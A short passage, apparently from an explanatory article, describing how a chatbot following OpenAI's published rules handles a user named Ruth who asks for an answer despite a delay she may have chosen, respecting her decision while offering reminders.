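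Ruth may write back that she understands all this and wants the answer anyway. Under OpenAI's published rules, the chatbot should then respect her decision. If she had chosen a delay that afternoon, it could remind her and offer to keep her company until the five minutes were up. Otherwise, it should briefly give her the answer again and ask the next day whether she would like to choose a delay.
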